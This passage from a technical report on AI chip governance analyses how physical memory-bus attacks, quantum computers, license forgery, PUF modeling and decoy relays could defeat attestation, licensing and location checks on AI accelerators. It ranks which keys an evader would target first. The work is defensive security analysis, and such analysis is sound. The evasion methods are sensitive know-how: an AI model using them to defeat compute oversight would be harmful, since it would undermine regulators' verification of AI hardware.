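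### Recording devices on the memory bus

The 2025 attacks are more relevant to chip governance because they broke the confidential-computing features that AI servers use. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. All three encrypt data before it travels from the processor to memory, to stop the machine's owner from reading it on the way.

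The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value, so someone watching the wires can recognize values that repeat. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* reports that two teams discovered this attack independently and published within days of each other.

In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue put a recording device between an Intel processor and its memory. They built the device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, writes that attestation reports forged with this key are indistinguishable from real ones.

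The European team's attack, Battering RAM, mainly lets the attacker alter protected data, while WireTap mainly reveals it (The Hacker News, 2025). The two teams' devices cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight.

Those attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. On October 28, 2025, the WireTap researchers and colleagues announced TEE.fail, which extended the method to DDR5, the memory used in current servers. The device still cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and it exposed keys on Intel and AMD machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three generations of affected server processors, including the Xeon 6.

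In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted the certification key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. This key is one level higher in Intel's chain of keys than the one extracted in WireTap. They used it to certify their own attestation keys, as the holder of an H100's identity key could.

### What the attacks did to Nvidia's attestation

The TEE.fail researchers took their keys from Intel and AMD processors, not from an Nvidia chip, but SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use stolen attestation keys to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing too. As with the forged Intel reports discussed earlier, a genuine report from the H100 gives no protection here. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine on the processor holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the H100, and that it has full control over the H100's configuration.

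Nvidia's own keys are harder to reach by this method. The H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor, so there is no socket for a recording device. Gu and colleagues expect that opening the package to probe the connections would probably destroy the chip.

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix in its announcement. Intel repeated that it does not promise its products will resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Nvidia's confidential computing is likewise not designed to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access, according to an Nvidia white paper cited in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026). For this reason, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by a hardware fingerprint instead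 of a stored key.

Intel and AMD openly exclude physical attacks from those their attestation is meant to withstand. This is defensible for cloud computing, where a large provider guards the building and has a reputation to protect, but it is a serious problem for chip governance, where the suspect may own the building. Until the manufacturers change the memory encryption in new processors, a regulator relying on their attestation would also have to guard or inspect the servers.

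### How a quantum break would differ

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Time or cost per key | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Public key | About $20,000 on average for 2048-bit RSA | New keys, or new devices |
| TPM-Fail | Many timed signatures, possibly over a network | Minutes to hours | Firmware update and new keys |
| EUCLEAK | The device itself | $11,000 of equipment, reusable | New device |
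| WireTap | The server itself | 45 minutes; under $1,000 of equipment, reusable | None offered |
| TEE.fail | The server itself | Under $1,000 of equipment, reusable | None offered |
| Quantum computer | Public key | Not yet possible | New algorithm and new keys |

After any of these attacks, the obvious first step is to revoke the stolen keys. Revocation worked in Estonia because the keys that certified the cards were sound. Nemec and colleagues found no weak keys in 173 root certificates that web browsers trust, 1,869 certificates below them, or the certificates that countries use to sign passports. A quantum computer, however, would break the certifying authorities' keys as well as the devices'. An attacker could then forge revocations for a rival's honest chips, in addition to passing off revoked chips as valid, as described earlier.

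ROCA is the closest parallel to a quantum attack because the attacker needs only the public key and leaves no trace on the device. But keys from Infineon's library had a pattern that an ordinary laptop could detect in microseconds, so Estonia could tell exactly which cards to suspend. A quantum attack would put every RSA and elliptic-curve key at risk, and no one could tell from the public keys which private keys an attacker had already computed.

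Some owners of keys affected by ROCA could protect themselves by choosing a different key length, because the formula made some lengths harder to break than others. A 4096-bit key would have taken more than a billion processor-years to break, and even a 1280-bit key was harder to break than a 2048-bit one. Other owners could switch to elliptic curves, as Estonia did. Neither change would protect against a quantum computer.

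The number of keys an attacker had to break also protected Estonia. At the original average of about $20,000 per key, breaking the keys of all 760,000 cards would have cost about $15 billion. The flaw did not affect the certificate authorities' keys, so an attacker could not avoid that cost by breaking one of those instead.

### Breaks that nobody reports

All these cases are public because researchers chose to publish them. They show how manufacturers and governments respond to a known flaw, but not how often someone finds one and keeps it secret. Infineon's flawed RSA library was in use by 2012 at the latest, five years before researchers exposed the flaw. Two teams found the same weakness in memory encryption within days of each other, so a third may well have found it earlier.

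The Estonian Information System Authority said it knew of no abuse of the flaw. However, it could not have detected an attacker computing a private key elsewhere. It could have noticed only later misuse of the key, such as a login or signature that a cardholder disputed.

Attackers also have a reason to hide a break. The newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna reported that a single confirmed crack would have legally required the police to void all of the roughly 750,000 cards. A similar rule for AI chips would encourage the owner of a secret quantum computer to use forged reports sparingly, because one exposed forgery could make the rest useless.

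Repairing AI chips would probably take longer than the seven months Estonia took to repair its cards. Estonia had one authority in charge, and the cards' owners wanted them to work again. An owner who was using a broken key to hide chips would not want to replace it, and a regulator would be unable to suspend those chips without first finding them.

### Leaks that post-quantum signatures would not stop

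A post-quantum algorithm would not have prevented the leaks from faulty hardware. If Intel had replaced ECDSA with ML-DSA but kept its memory encryption, the encrypted values would still have repeated, and an attacker could have looked for the new secrets in the same traffic. Like ECDSA, ML-DSA uses a fresh secret number in each signature to hide the private key. A chip whose timing or electromagnetic signals revealed those numbers could leak its key, as the TPMs and the YubiKey did.

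ROCA was different because the flaw was in a formula for generating RSA primes, so any other kind of key would have avoided it. But a faulty library could also generate predictable post-quantum keys. Certification offers limited protection, since devices using Infineon's library had passed US government and Common Criteria evaluations. Nemec and colleagues complain that the Common Criteria process awards extra points when a design is hard for attackers to obtain. They argue that this secrecy delayed the flaw's discovery and let it spread to more devices.

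They recommend generating a key with two or more independent implementations, so that a mistake in one does not expose the key. A chip with a hybrid signature could follow the same principle by using separately written code for its elliptic-curve and post-quantum halves. That would protect the chip against a quantum computer and against a mistake in either program, but it might not protect against TEE.fail, because a single recording device could monitor both halves if they used the same memory.

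## Which keys an early quantum computer would attack first

The owner of an early quantum computer would have to choose which keys to attack, because there would be few such machines and each key would occupy a whole machine for minutes, days or weeks. A similar limit helped protect Estonia's identity cards, because there were so many of them and an attacker had to pay to break each key separately.

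### The cost of one key

Physical qubits are so error-prone that a long computation needs error correction, which combines many of them into one reliable logical qubit. The number of logical qubits needed determines how large the machine must be. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1. Each Toffoli gate uses up specially prepared qubits called magic states, so it takes more time and resources than most other operations.

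In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues estimated what a quantum computer would need to compute a private key on the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. One version of their attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, assuming superconducting qubits that each connect to four neighbors on a flat chip and make about one error in a thousand operations. The two versions would take about 23 and 18 minutes if the control system reacted in 10 microseconds and each Toffoli gate took 15 microseconds.

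The team kept its circuits secret, but *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) soon described similar ones, so outsiders can now check the logical qubit and gate counts. The published circuits use about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates than the team's. The running time and the number of physical qubits are less certain because they depend on hardware that nobody has built.

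Other designs need far fewer physical qubits, usually because they assume better error correction or more connections between qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), from the company Oratomic, uses neutral atoms. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) uses trapped ions. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses superconducting circuits that suppress one of the two main kinds of error. For RSA, the main estimates come from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) and *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026). Babbush and colleagues put the Pinnacle design's running time at nearly a month.

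| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 62 minutes |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | A few days |
| Häner and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
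| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | RSA-2048 | About 100,000 | Nearly a month |

Some of the lowest estimates come from companies building the hardware. Häner and colleagues work for IonQ, which released their estimate on the day of its investor meeting, according to *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026). In *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint for Breaking 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Signatures*, IonQ concedes that no existing machine could run the attack but says the result fits its hardware plans for 2028. Pappalardo and colleagues, at the company Alice & Bob, assume qubits that go about 100 years between errors of one kind, far longer than anyone has measured.

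An attack may also fail and have to start again. Quantum Computing Report gives the ion machine a proven success rate of at least 40.7% per attempt, or up to 63.3% under common mathematical assumptions. Breaking a key would then take between 41 and 63 days on average.

The earliest machines may not stay free of errors long enough to finish one attempt. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) splits the computation into 102 shorter runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, and combines the results on an ordinary computer. The method recovered the key in all 563 simulated trials. But the runs add up to 1.2 billion Toffoli gates, about 30 times as many as one attempt with the IonQ design. A weaker machine could therefore break keys, but far fewer of them.

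### P-384 and RSA-3072

Estimates for Bitcoin's curve apply only roughly to Nvidia's keys, which use the larger curve P-384 wherever the documentation names one. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking a key on a 384-bit curve takes 1,973 logical qubits, compared with 1,333 for a 256-bit curve. However, the paper's circuits are slow. By its formula, a 384-bit key needs about 55 billion Toffoli gates, which would take almost ten days at the speed Babbush and colleagues assume.

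Schrottenloher's circuits would be much faster. Bitcoin's curve uses a prime number that allows shortcuts, and without them the faster version needs 84 million Toffoli gates for a 256-bit key. A 384-bit key like Nvidia's would take 44 point additions instead of 28, each with about 2.25 times as many gates, for a total of roughly 290 million gates, or 71 minutes. The version that saves qubits would take about 91 minutes. A reasonable working estimate for an Nvidia key is therefore 80 minutes, on a machine with 1,800 to 2,200 logical qubits. A machine just large enough to steal bitcoin would probably need more qubits to forge an H100's report.

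RSA keys would take longer still to break. Luo and colleagues note that NIST rates RSA-3072 as about as strong as a 256-bit curve against ordinary computers. Against a quantum computer, RSA-3072 is stronger. If the work grows with the cube of the key's length, RSA-3072 would take 3.4 times as long to break as RSA-2048. The machine that Pappalardo and colleagues describe, which could break a 256-bit curve key in an hour, would need about 11 days. Gidney's design would need up to three and a half weeks. If Nvidia signs its firmware with RSA-3072, that key would not be safe, but it might outlast the company's elliptic-curve keys by a few years.

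### How long the attacker has

Babbush and colleagues classify attacks on cryptocurrencies mainly by how much time the attacker has. In an "at-rest" attack, the public key has been visible for a long time, so the attacker can spend days or months attacking it. Most governance keys are exposed this way, including those of certificate authorities, license authorizers, firmware signers and individual H100s.

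An "on-spend" attack must finish before a deadline. Many Bitcoin addresses reveal their public key only when the owner spends from them, and a thief then has about ten minutes on average before the network records the payment. In chip governance, the closest existing example is the key that signs Nvidia's cloud verdicts, whose certificate lasts 24 hours. An attacker who computed that key in 80 minutes could issue false verdicts for the rest of the 24 hours. An owner who wants to alter the traffic between a driver and an H100 has to compute their shared secret before the session ends.

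Future chips could keep their public keys secret until they reply to a verifier. The verifier would store a hash of each public key, and the chip would send the key itself with its signed reply. If the verifier accepted each key only once, a forger would have to compute the private key before the genuine reply arrived.

An attacker facing a deadline can complete the first half of the computation in advance, because it depends only on the curve, and then wait for a public key. This cuts the time for a Bitcoin key to 9 or 12 minutes, and would cut the time for a P-384 key from 80 minutes to about 40. Babbush and colleagues cite a calculation in which 11 prepared machines working together were 6.5 times faster than one. Even then, the attacker would need several minutes, while a location check allows only milliseconds.

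The "on-setup" attacks described earlier recover the secret behind a proof system's trusted setup. They have no deadline and need only one quantum computation. A license key fixed in silicon is almost as good a target as that secret, because the authorizer cannot replace the key after the attack.

### Fast and slow machines

The type of quantum computer determines which deadlines an attacker can meet. According to Babbush and colleagues, basic operations take 100 to 1,000 times longer on neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines than on superconducting, photonic and silicon ones. A slower machine could carry out at-rest and on-setup attacks, but probably not on-spend attacks.

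Speeding up a slow machine would take many extra qubits. Breaking a Bitcoin key in nine minutes requires producing half a million magic states a second. A fast machine would need about 25,000 physical qubits for this, a small addition to the 500,000 it already has, while a slow one would need 2.5 million. Babbush and colleagues therefore expect fast machines to become capable of both kinds of attack at about the same time and slow machines to threaten long-exposed keys first, but nobody knows which type of machine will be built first.

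### A million chip keys or one license key

Suppose one machine could break a key every ten minutes and ran continuously. It would recover 52,560 keys a year, so a million chip keys would take 19 years. A single license key or provisioner's key would take ten minutes. More realistic times make the difference even larger.

| Machine | Average time per key | Keys per year | Time for a million keys |
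|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10 minutes | 52,560 | 19 years |
| Fast machine, P-384 | 80 minutes | 6,570 | 152 years |
| Ion machine, 256-bit curve | 41 days | 9 | More than 110,000 years |

Attackers could save time by breaking keys in batches. Babbush and colleagues explain that sharing work among several keys in one computation reduced an earlier estimate by Daniel Litinski from about 200 million Toffoli gates per key to 50 million, though some of the savings require many more qubits. With the same fourfold saving, breaking a million P-384 keys would take 38 years on one fast machine, or less than five months on a hundred. The large number of chips therefore offers protection only while quantum computers are scarce.

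### Ranking the keys

A key is a better target if it covers many chips, its public half is easy to find, its owner can't replace it, and nobody would notice a forgery. The following ranking assumes that all the proposed mechanisms are in use with RSA or elliptic-curve keys.

| Key | Reach | Where the attacker finds it | Replacement | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. License authorizer | Every chip in a batch | In the firmware, or from one license | Impossible if printed in the circuit | Low |
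| 2. Firmware signing | Every chip of a model | On the owner's computer | Hard if the startup code is permanent | Low in an undeclared data center |
| 3. Root and provisioning authorities | Any number of invented chips | In published certificates | New certificates for every chip | High with a sales register |
| 4. Reference values | Every chip checked against the files | In published certificates | Software update | Moderate, because verifiers can compare files |
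| 5. Timestamp authority | Every record it could have stamped | In its certificate | Easy for new records only | Depends on hashes that others saved |
| 6. Proof setup | Every proof that uses it | In the public parameters | New proof system | Very low |
| 7. Single chip | One chip | In its certificate | Impossible if fused | Low if the original stays silent |

Forged firmware can do more than a forged license unless a fixed circuit checks the license. The firmware key still ranks second because the attacker would also have to write working firmware for a chip whose maker keeps most of the code secret, while a forged license is only a short message. But no AI chip requires a usage license yet, so in 2026 the firmware key would be the most valuable target on the list, unless Nvidia already protects it with a hash-based signature.

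The key that signs reference values ranks below the certificate authorities' keys as a target, because a false list of those values helps only an owner who has a real chip with bad firmware. Nvidia could also replace this key with a software update.

Breaking the timestamp authority's key would affect many records, but an attacker who wants to forge a record from 2026 can usually wait until quantum computers are cheaper. The attacker can't wait if an archive is about to renew its timestamps, because the false token has to be in the archive before the renewal. Proof setups rank lower because no regulator yet relies on proofs of training, but they would rise quickly if one did.

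### The case for attacking a few chips

An attacker who wants to stay hidden might reverse part of this ranking and attack a genuine chip's key before the provisioner's key. A register of genuine chips would reject an invented H100, and the unlisted chip's valid certificate would be strong evidence that someone else was using the provisioner's key. Nvidia could then stop trusting that key, and governments would suspect that somebody had a working quantum computer. Copying the key of a chip already on the register would not raise these suspicions.

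This quieter approach is practical only on a small scale. At 80 minutes per key, a fast machine would need 56 days to copy 1,000 chips, 18 months to copy 10,000 and 15 years to copy 100,000. The ion machine could not copy enough chips to hide even a modest cluster.

Poorly designed checks would make the attacker's work much easier. Suppose a regulator asks 500 of an owner's 10,000 chips for a report each year, spreads the requests out and allows a day for each reply. The owner could wait for each request and compute only that chip's key. This would take 28 days of machine time a year, whereas computing all 10,000 keys in advance would take 18 months. If all 500 requests arrived together, one machine could not compute the keys by the deadline. For location checks, the owner would need every key beforehand.

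The need for secrecy is a good reason to avoid attacking the provisioner's key, but a weak reason to avoid the license key, because no sales register would expose a forged license. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would therefore still do best to start with the authorizer's license key if the scheme uses licensing. If the scheme relies only on attestation and a sales register, chip keys would be among the first targets.

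The owner of an early machine might also have more valuable targets than chip governance keys. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoin in old addresses whose public keys are permanently visible. A thief would probably start there, whereas a government trying to evade a treaty might prefer the governance keys. Babbush and colleagues also warn that developers may become more secretive as their machines approach the size needed to break these keys, so a theft could be the first sign that such a machine exists.

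### Hiding and rotating keys

Bitcoin addresses that hide the public key behind a hash are safe from at-rest attacks until the owner spends from them. Nvidia could copy part of this protection by restricting access to chip certificates, which it now gives to anyone who asks. That would make it harder for an outsider to frame an honest owner, but it would not stop dishonest owners, who can request the certificate from their own chips.

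License authorizers could hide their future public keys by storing only the keys' hashes on the chip and revealing a new key each week. An attacker who needs 41 days to break a key would finish after it had been replaced, but one who needs 80 minutes could forge licenses for most of the week. The chip would also need a clock that its owner can't reset. If the chip moved to the next key only when it received a new license, the owner could withhold that license and keep attacking the old key.

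Very short key lifetimes would improve the protection, but a chip that can check hashes of keys can also check a hash-based signature. The signature is simpler because its security doesn't depend on keys expiring before an attacker can break them.

A certificate authority could rotate its provisioner's key every month. This would limit the damage only if verifiers had a protected list of the certificates each key had issued. Otherwise, an attacker who broke an old key could backdate new certificates. Even with such a list, the attacker could break the root authority's key instead, because the root must certify each new provisioner. Babbush and colleagues recommend rotating some cryptocurrency keys as a temporary measure that makes attacks harder but doesn't remove the weakness.

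If an early quantum computer is slow, hiding and rotating keys would make cloud verdict keys, provisioner keys and well-designed license keys less attractive targets. Neither measure would do much to protect a root key, a firmware key in permanent startup code, a license key built into a circuit or the public parameters of a proof setup. Those four would be the best targets, so defenders who have time to convert only a few keys should start with them.

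## Experiments with shared secrets and hardware fingerprints

Shor's algorithm starts from a public key, so it is useless against a chip that doesn't have one. Such a chip can prove its identity with a secret it shares with the verifier, or with a hardware fingerprint, which consists of small physical differences between its circuits and those of other chips. Shared secrets are old and well tested, and the main difficulty is deciding who may hold the copies. Fingerprints for AI chips are much newer, and researchers have tried them on only a few dozen chips.

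### A challenge answered with a shared key

Suppose a manufacturer burns a random 256-bit key into each chip and gives a regulator a copy. To check a chip, the regulator sends it a nonce. The chip returns its report with a MAC over the nonce and the report, which the regulator verifies. An attacker who has recorded a million of these exchanges still has to guess the key, which is impractical even with Grover's search.

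The weak point is the regulator's copy of every chip's key. A file of keys for a million chips takes up only 32 megabytes, and anyone who stole it could impersonate all of those chips. As with any MAC, the regulator could also forge the reports it is meant to check.

The manufacturer can avoid storing a million keys by deriving them from one master key. Chip 57's key would be the MAC of the number 57 under the master key, chip 58's would be the MAC of 58, and so on. Someone who extracts chip 57's key learns nothing about chip 58's, because working back to the master key is as hard as guessing it. The master key is only 32 bytes long, and anyone who obtains it can compute every chip's key, but it can stay inside one guarded machine that computes chip keys on request.

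Derived keys can also prevent rival governments from forging chip reports to each other. Chip 57 could compute the MAC of the word "Washington" under its own key to get a key for the United States, and the MAC of "Beijing" to get one for China. Each government would receive only its own set of keys. China could still forge a report addressed to itself, but the United States would reject it because it would check with a different key.

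Neither government could convince the other of a violation, however, because its only evidence would be a tag it could have made itself. They would have to query the chip again together, and by then the owner might have restored the approved firmware. Whoever writes the keys into the chips knows them all, so each government would want to install its own keys at the factory, which is possible only for chips that have not been made yet.

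Two governments could instead split a single key. If the key is 1011, one might hold 0110 and the other 1101. The key has a 1 wherever the shares differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Each share on its own fits every possible key equally well, so a quantum computer can't work out the key from one share.

If the governments combined their shares to check a tag, they would reveal the key. They could instead use a sealed machine that both trust, or secure multiparty computation, which calculates with the shares without combining them. It would be simpler to give the chip two keys and have it return two tags.

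### The size of an AES block

In Petrie's off-switch design, each AES-256 block would store its key in antifuses, tiny links that the manufacturer can program only once. The authorizer would encrypt the block's nonce with the same key, and the block would check the result.

Petrie writes that an AES circuit protected against leaks through its power use takes up 20 square micrometers on a 40-nanometer manufacturing process, a figure that is almost certainly wrong. The paper he cites, *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), reports a circuit at least 55% smaller than the best earlier one with similar protection. *Ultra-low Energy Circuit Building Blocks for Security Technologies*, by Mathew, Satpathy and colleagues at Intel, describes a very compact AES circuit that takes up 2,200 square micrometers, even on a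 finer 22-nanometer process and with a shorter 128-bit key. That circuit needs 1,940 logic gates, and at its density 20 square micrometers would hold about 18.

Petrie's conclusion still holds after the correction. With four transistors per gate, 10,000 circuits like Intel's would use about 78 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.1%. Protecting the circuits against leaks might triple that, and the longer key would add a little more, but the total would still be well under 1%.

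AES blocks could also let two governments jointly control a chip, and a quantum computer would not undo that control. One government could hold the keys to half the blocks and the other the keys to the rest. The chip needs every block's function, so it would run only with licenses from both. Either government could shut the chip down by refusing to renew its licenses, which may be more power than a treaty's members want to give one another.

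### How long a keyless block lasts

Each of Petrie's keyless blocks shares a list of 10,000 random bits with the authorizer, and each license must contain the 50 bits that the nonce specifies. He allows for about 100 licenses over five years, roughly one a month plus some extra for restarts. Together, these licenses reveal at most 5,000 bits, half the list, to the chip's owner.

A typical nonce then requires 25 bits that the owner knows and 25 that the owner doesn't. Petrie concludes that forging a license would take roughly 2<sup>25</sup> guesses, about 34 million. With a one-second delay per guess, this would take about a year.

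This is a fair upper limit if the block keeps asking for the same 50 bits until it gets them. If each failed guess brings a fresh nonce, the owner can do much better, because some nonces happen to ask mostly for known bits. Each position has a one-half chance of being known, and then the owner is certainly right. Otherwise the owner guesses, and is right half the time. The chance of getting one position right is therefore

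1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

and the chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)<sup>50</sup>. The expected number of tries is

(4/3)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 1.8 million

At one second per try, this takes about three weeks. If generating the nonce and checking the license each take a second, it takes about six weeks. A forged license lasts a month, so the owner could produce new ones about as fast as the block used them up. The owner could also attack all of a chip's keyless blocks at the same time, since each block imposes its own delay.

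The calculation assumes that the bits and positions are random and that the block never locks after repeated failures. It also assumes that the owner knows half of the list, which is pessimistic because 100 random selections of 50 positions would overlap and reveal only about 3,940 bits. The owner would then need about 68 million tries on average, which would take more than two years at one second each.

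But an owner can learn bits faster by asking for more licenses. The block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. An owner who reported a power cut every week would therefore collect about 260 licenses in five years and learn about 73% of the list. A forgery would then take about 1,500 tries, or 25 minutes. The authorizer would have to cap the number of licenses per block, even for owners with a plausible reason for asking for more.

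A larger list is an easy fix. If the block held 20,000 bits and each license contained 100, an owner who knew half the list would need (4/3)<sup>100</sup> tries, which would take almost 100,000 years at one per second.

### Keys made from manufacturing differences

Antifuses keep their contents when the power is off, so an attacker with a good enough microscope may be able to read them. A PUF instead re-creates its secret from manufacturing differences each time the chip starts. In Intel's version, each cell contains two matching inverters, circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and vice versa. The chip forces the pair into an unstable balance and then releases it. Slight differences between the inverters decide whether the cell settles at 0 or 1.

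Closely matched cells don't always settle the same way each time. In an array of 250,000 cells, Mathew and colleagues measured errors in up to 8.5% of the bits as the voltage varied. Reading each cell several times and taking the majority reduced this to 6%. Aging the cells with heat and high voltage, which strengthens each cell's existing bias, reduced it to 4.6%. Ignoring the most unstable cells brought it below 1%, and an error-correcting code corrected the remaining errors, so the chip recovered the same key every time.

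Whether a PUF-derived key resists a quantum computer depends on how the chip uses it. If the chip uses the key to compute MACs, Shor's algorithm does not apply. If the chip uses it as the seed for an elliptic-curve key pair, it still has to publish the public key, and the attacker can compute the private key from that. The PUF then adds no protection, because the attacker doesn't need to copy or touch it.

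### Circuits that answer challenges directly

Some PUFs respond to challenges without producing a key. *A novel reliability attack of Physical Unclonable Functions* (2024) describes the best-known type, the arbiter PUF. An electrical pulse splits in two, and the copies race through a series of stages. Each bit of the challenge sets the paths through one stage. A detector at the end outputs 1 if the upper copy arrives first and 0 if the lower one does. The manufacturer records a chip's responses to many random challenges before selling it, and the verifier later uses each challenge once.

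A circuit with 64 stages has 2<sup>64</sup> possible challenges, far too many for an owner to record. But each stage adds a small delay to one pulse or the other, depending on the challenge, so about 65 numbers describe the entire circuit. An owner who collects enough answers can estimate those numbers and predict the answer to every other challenge.

In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010) used standard machine learning to predict a PUF's answers. For a simulated 64-stage circuit, 2,555 recorded answers were enough to predict new ones with 99% accuracy. A real PUF makes occasional errors, so the verifier has to tolerate a few wrong bits, and a model that accurate would pass the check.

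To make modeling harder, an XOR arbiter PUF gives the same challenge to several arbiter circuits and returns 1 only if an odd number of them answer 1. The 2010 attacks defeated XOR arbiter PUFs up to a certain size, and later attacks go further. *Noise-Resilient Neural Network-Based Adversarial Attack Modeling for XOR Physical Unclonable Functions* reports 99% accuracy on large XOR designs with clean data and as low as 96% with noisy data. The attacks in *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* needed about a tenth as many recorded answers as earlier ones, on real chips as well as in simulations.

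An owner who can query a chip freely could train a model of its PUF without a quantum computer and put that model on a decoy server. Replacing an elliptic-curve key with an arbiter PUF would therefore make the secret easier to obtain, since an ordinary computer can learn the PUF's behavior today and nobody can compute the key yet. It is safer to keep the PUF's output inside the chip and use it as a MAC key.

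### Fingerprinting GPUs with software

Tee and Happel's method needs no special circuit, so it could work on chips already on sale. Each of the GPU's processing units runs one thread (a single sequence of instructions), and the threads race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The value a thread reads shows its place in the order. The order differs slightly from chip to chip, and the program records it over many rounds.

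A random seed determines which thread competes in each unit and how long it waits. The same chip gives a different fingerprint for each seed, so an owner can't answer a new seed by replaying an old reply. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many secret seeds before selling the chip, and the verifier would later send the chip one of those seeds.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s, close relatives of the H100, and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They treated eight of every ten runs as the register and tried to identify the chip from the other two by finding the registered fingerprint with the smallest total difference. One run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. Guessing would have succeeded about 4% of the time.

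Every chip in the test was on the register, so the method never had to reject an unknown one. A regulator would have the harder task of detecting unknown chips, which requires setting a maximum difference between the new fingerprint and the registered one. Fingerprints from the same H200 occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit would raise false alarms, while a loose one might let a similar unregistered chip pass.

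The results may also not hold for larger numbers of chips. Twenty-four chips form 276 pairs, but a million form about 500 billion, and some of those may be much more alike than any of the 276. The confidence interval for the 100% result extends down to 98.5%, and at that rate a data center with 10,000 chips would have 150 failures.

### The trouble with a three-second reply

Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is very long for a location check, because every millisecond of round-trip time allows the chip to be another 100 kilometers away by fiber. An owner who made the program 1% faster, by rewriting it or raising the chip's clock speed, would have the answer 29 milliseconds early. In that time, a signal could travel to a chip 2,900 kilometers away and back. With that speedup, the company that shipped its chips from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen could forward each seed to the real chips and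 still reply on time.

Tee and Happel recognize the danger of overclocking and faster code but have not measured how much time either would save. To keep the hidden distance under 100 kilometers, a landmark would need an estimate of the program's fastest possible running time that is accurate to within a millisecond, or about one part in 2,900.

Distance-bounding protocols cope with slow signatures by timing a quick exchange first and authenticating it afterward. A fingerprint can't replace that final signature, because anyone with access to the chip can run the fingerprinting program on any seed, whereas a chip with firmware that follows the protocol signs only exchanges it took part in. A decoy in Kuala Lumpur could complete the timed exchange and then get the fingerprint from the real chip in Shenzhen without time pressure.

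### Maps of a chip's memory delays

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* uses a different fingerprint, based on how long each processing unit takes to reach various parts of the chip's memory. These delays depend on where the units are, so the full set of delays forms a map of the chip. On one GPU that ran at full load for six hours, a unit's delay typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles.

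The study's identity test is much weaker evidence. The program distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different products with 170 and 188 active units, so a verifier could have told them apart by counting units.

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) compares two data-center chips of the same model. Their average delays differed by only 0.3 cycles, but the pattern of delays across each chip's units was different enough for a classifier to tell the chips apart every time. An hour of heavy use left the overall pattern unchanged but altered its finer details, so a program trained on an idle chip to recognize individual units was right only 8.5% of the time on a busy one. Retraining it on the busy chip raised this to 91.4%.

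| Study | Chips compared | Same model | Correctly told apart | Reply depends on a fresh seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tee and Happel | 24 | Yes | 98.8% from one run, 100% from two | Yes |
| Alpay and Başaran | 2 | Yes | 100% | No |
| *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* | 2 | No | 100% | No |

A stable map is also easy to copy. Alpay and Başaran found that one number for each processing unit and one for each probed part of memory explained 87% of the variation in delays. A second number for each raised this to 98%. An owner could measure a chip before moving it, then leave behind a decoy that calculated the delays from fewer than a thousand stored numbers and added a little noise. The topology certificates are meant for customers who rent a GPU and run the measurement themselves, but in chip governance the measurement may be run by the owner suspected of moving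 the chip.

The same study placed a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and rejected all 11 false locations the researchers tried. The researchers argue that a relay would fail because a proxy near the landmarks could not reproduce the real chip's map. But the landmarks timed replies from a network port on the host computer, not from the GPU, so a decoy in the claimed city could answer them while a chip somewhere else produced the map. The researchers also say that the guarantee is not tamper-proof, since a host can cut the power or refuse to run the probe.

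### Making a decoy do real work

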